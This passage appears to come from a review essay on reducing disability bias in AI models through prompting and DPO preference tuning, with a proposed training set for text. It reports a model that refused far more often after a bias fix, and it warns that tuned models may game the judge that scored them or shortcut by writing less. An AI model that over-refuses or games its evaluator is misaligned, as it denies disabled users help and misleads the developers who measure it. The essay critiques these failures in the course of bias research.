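| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3% | 31.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 25.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.8% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o mini stopped making unsupported inferences but refused much more often. A developer who measured only bias would have seen the improvement and missed the added refusals. A blind person who relied on the model for descriptions might prefer an occasional bad guess to no description.

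The researchers then used DPO on the two small models in the last rows of the table. They generated two captions for each of 1,045 single-person photographs, one neutral and one for a prompt that mentioned disability. If the judge found a fault in the disability caption, the neutral caption became the preferred answer.

The researchers report that DPO reduced unsupported inference more than prompting did and eliminated stereotypes and deficit-based framing. They conclude that changing a model's weights is critical for reliable improvement. This is hard to accept because the better prompt had already reduced stereotypes and deficit-based framing to 0% in both models, and left at most 4.8% of descriptions with unsupported inferences. Even before correction, only 0.2% of InternVL3-2B's descriptions and 2.2% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's had deficit-based framing.

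Another difficulty is that the same judge labeled the training pairs and scored the results, so the models may have learned to score well with that judge in particular. Training would still have a practical advantage if it worked without a carefully worded prompt, since most users will never write one.

### Why the same pairs would not suit a chatbot

In every training pair, the preferred caption came from a prompt that did not mention disability. This makes sense when no disability is visible in the photograph, but the simplest thing a model can learn from such pairs is to ignore any mention of disability.

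That lesson would often produce worse answers in conversation. If an autistic woman asks how to prepare for a hospital stay, she may want to know that she can request a quiet room or bring a written summary of how she communicates. Under the image study's method, a developer would generate one answer with the diagnosis and one without it, then choose the second whenever the judge found a fault in the first. The developer could instead correct the fault in the first answer and keep its advice about the hospital.

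The descriptions that mentioned disability were usually longer, so a model could reduce the loss partly through another shortcut, writing less. *VaPR* (2025) warns that methods for generating preference data often overlook differences in length and style between the two answers. A model that learned to write less from the captions might seem less biased but also give disabled people less complete advice.

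### The loss of an autistic voice

Preference tuning might also make models worse at writing the way autistic people do. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* that safety training has already done this. They asked ten models, none larger than 20 billion parameters, to rewrite Reddit sentences from the AUTALIC dataset twice, once as an autistic person talking to other autistic people and once as a neurotypical person talking to other neurotypical people.

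The models failed in several ways:

- Mistral NeMo returned the heading "Rewritten Sentence:" with nothing after it when asked for an autistic voice.
- Dolphin Mistral invented new content based on stereotypes of each audience.
- Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 14B often described the task instead of doing it.

Rizvi and colleagues attribute these failures to training on the preferences of a neurotypical majority, and they claim that the distortion increases with the intensity of safety training. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after safety training, but they compared models that also differed in size, pretraining data and purpose. Dolphin Mistral is an "uncensored" model, so safety training is unlikely to explain its stereotypes.

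Their measurements show only a small difference between the two voices. The neurotypical rewrites scored 0.019 higher for wording shared with the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two sets preserved meaning equally well. Both sets were much more positive than the originals, by about 0.30 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), but the autistic rewrites were only 0.01 more positive than the neurotypical ones. This pattern looks more like the general cheerfulness that Bombieri and colleagues found in models' posts than a specific failure to represent autistic people.

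The evidence for empty output is also inconsistent. Mistral NeMo supposedly wrote nothing but a heading in the autistic voice and sensible paraphrases in the neurotypical one, yet the similarity between the two sets of output was 0.859 out of 1. A heading and a full sentence should not be that similar. Many of the neurotypical rewrites may have been empty too, in which case the problem was not specific to autism.

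The researchers excluded two models from the main analysis but still use their results as evidence. The highest similarity between the two voices comes from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with a two-token output vocabulary. The researchers also use GPT-OSS Safeguard, which they excluded because its rewrites were invalid, to support the claim that the largest model did worst.

The prompt may have caused some of the failures. In it, the researchers told the models to rewrite a sentence, explain their reasoning and save everything in an Excel file, and "file" and "excel" were among the words the models most often added. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of this instruction and safety training. They also print the prompt for the autistic voice but not the neurotypical one, so readers can't confirm that the two were otherwise identical.

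The failures are real whatever caused them, and they would frustrate an autistic person who wanted help with a blunt forum post. To find the cause, researchers could compare published versions of a model from before and after preference tuning. They could have both versions edit posts by consenting autistic writers, then ask the writers which edits still sound like them. AUTALIC is less suitable because it includes hostile remarks about autistic people, and it isn't clear what an authentic autistic version of an insult would be.

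### A training set for text

A developer could avoid the main weakness of the image experiment by pairing each good answer with one that has a specific fault. The faults should include deficit-based framing, idealisation, evasion and missing facts, because training against only one could encourage the others.

| Fault | Question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit-based framing | "My new colleague Nadia is autistic. What should I know?" | "Ask Nadia how she likes to work. She may prefer written instructions." | "Nadia will struggle in a team. She may prefer written instructions." |
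| Idealisation | The same question | The same answer | "Nadia will spot details everyone else misses. She may prefer written instructions." |
| Evasion | "Is epilepsy more common in autistic people?" | "Yes, it is more common than in the general population." | "Every autistic person is different, so it's best to ask a doctor." |
| Loss of facts | "Help me fill in a support form for my son. He runs into traffic." | "He needs an adult within reach near roads because he runs into traffic." | "He has lots of energy and benefits from support outdoors." |

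Other pairs should stop the model from learning crude rules. If someone asks for the DSM-5 criteria, the preferred answer should include the manual's phrase "persistent deficits", so that the model doesn't learn to avoid the word "deficits" everywhere. If an autistic user asks how to boil an egg, the preferred answer shouldn't mention autism, but if the same user asks about a hospital stay, it should include advice that takes autism into account. The preferred answer should be the longer one in about half the pairs.

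A language model could draft the answers, but people should decide what counts as a good answer. Smith and colleagues found that disabled participants valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of comments by other disabled people. Disabled editors could therefore revise the drafts, and a specialist could check the medical claims. The rejected answers need less editing, but someone should confirm that each has the intended fault and no other.

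An automatic scorer could help to find candidate answers. Phutane and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to label the eight kinds of harm in their hiring study, so it may detect idealised answers as well as negative ones. Their definitions are broad, so it would be safer to use the scorer to choose which answers people read first than to label the pairs.

The experiment by Lai and colleagues and the one on image descriptions each used roughly a thousand examples. Three people spending five minutes each on 1,000 pairs would need 250 hours in total, which is feasible for a small organisation. Both experiments trained small models, so a leading chatbot might need more pairs, or might already answer many of these questions well.

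The developer could begin with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then apply DPO to the pairs. It should also test the original model with a carefully written system prompt. If the prompt works just as well, training is worth the extra work mainly for a model that many companies build on.

For the final comparison, the developer should use new questions and judges who did not label the training pairs. The questions should include other conditions, because a model trained only on autism might start describing depression as a difference to accept, even to someone who wants treatment for it. Autistic writers could also submit their own posts for light editing and say whether the angry or sarcastic ones kept their tone.
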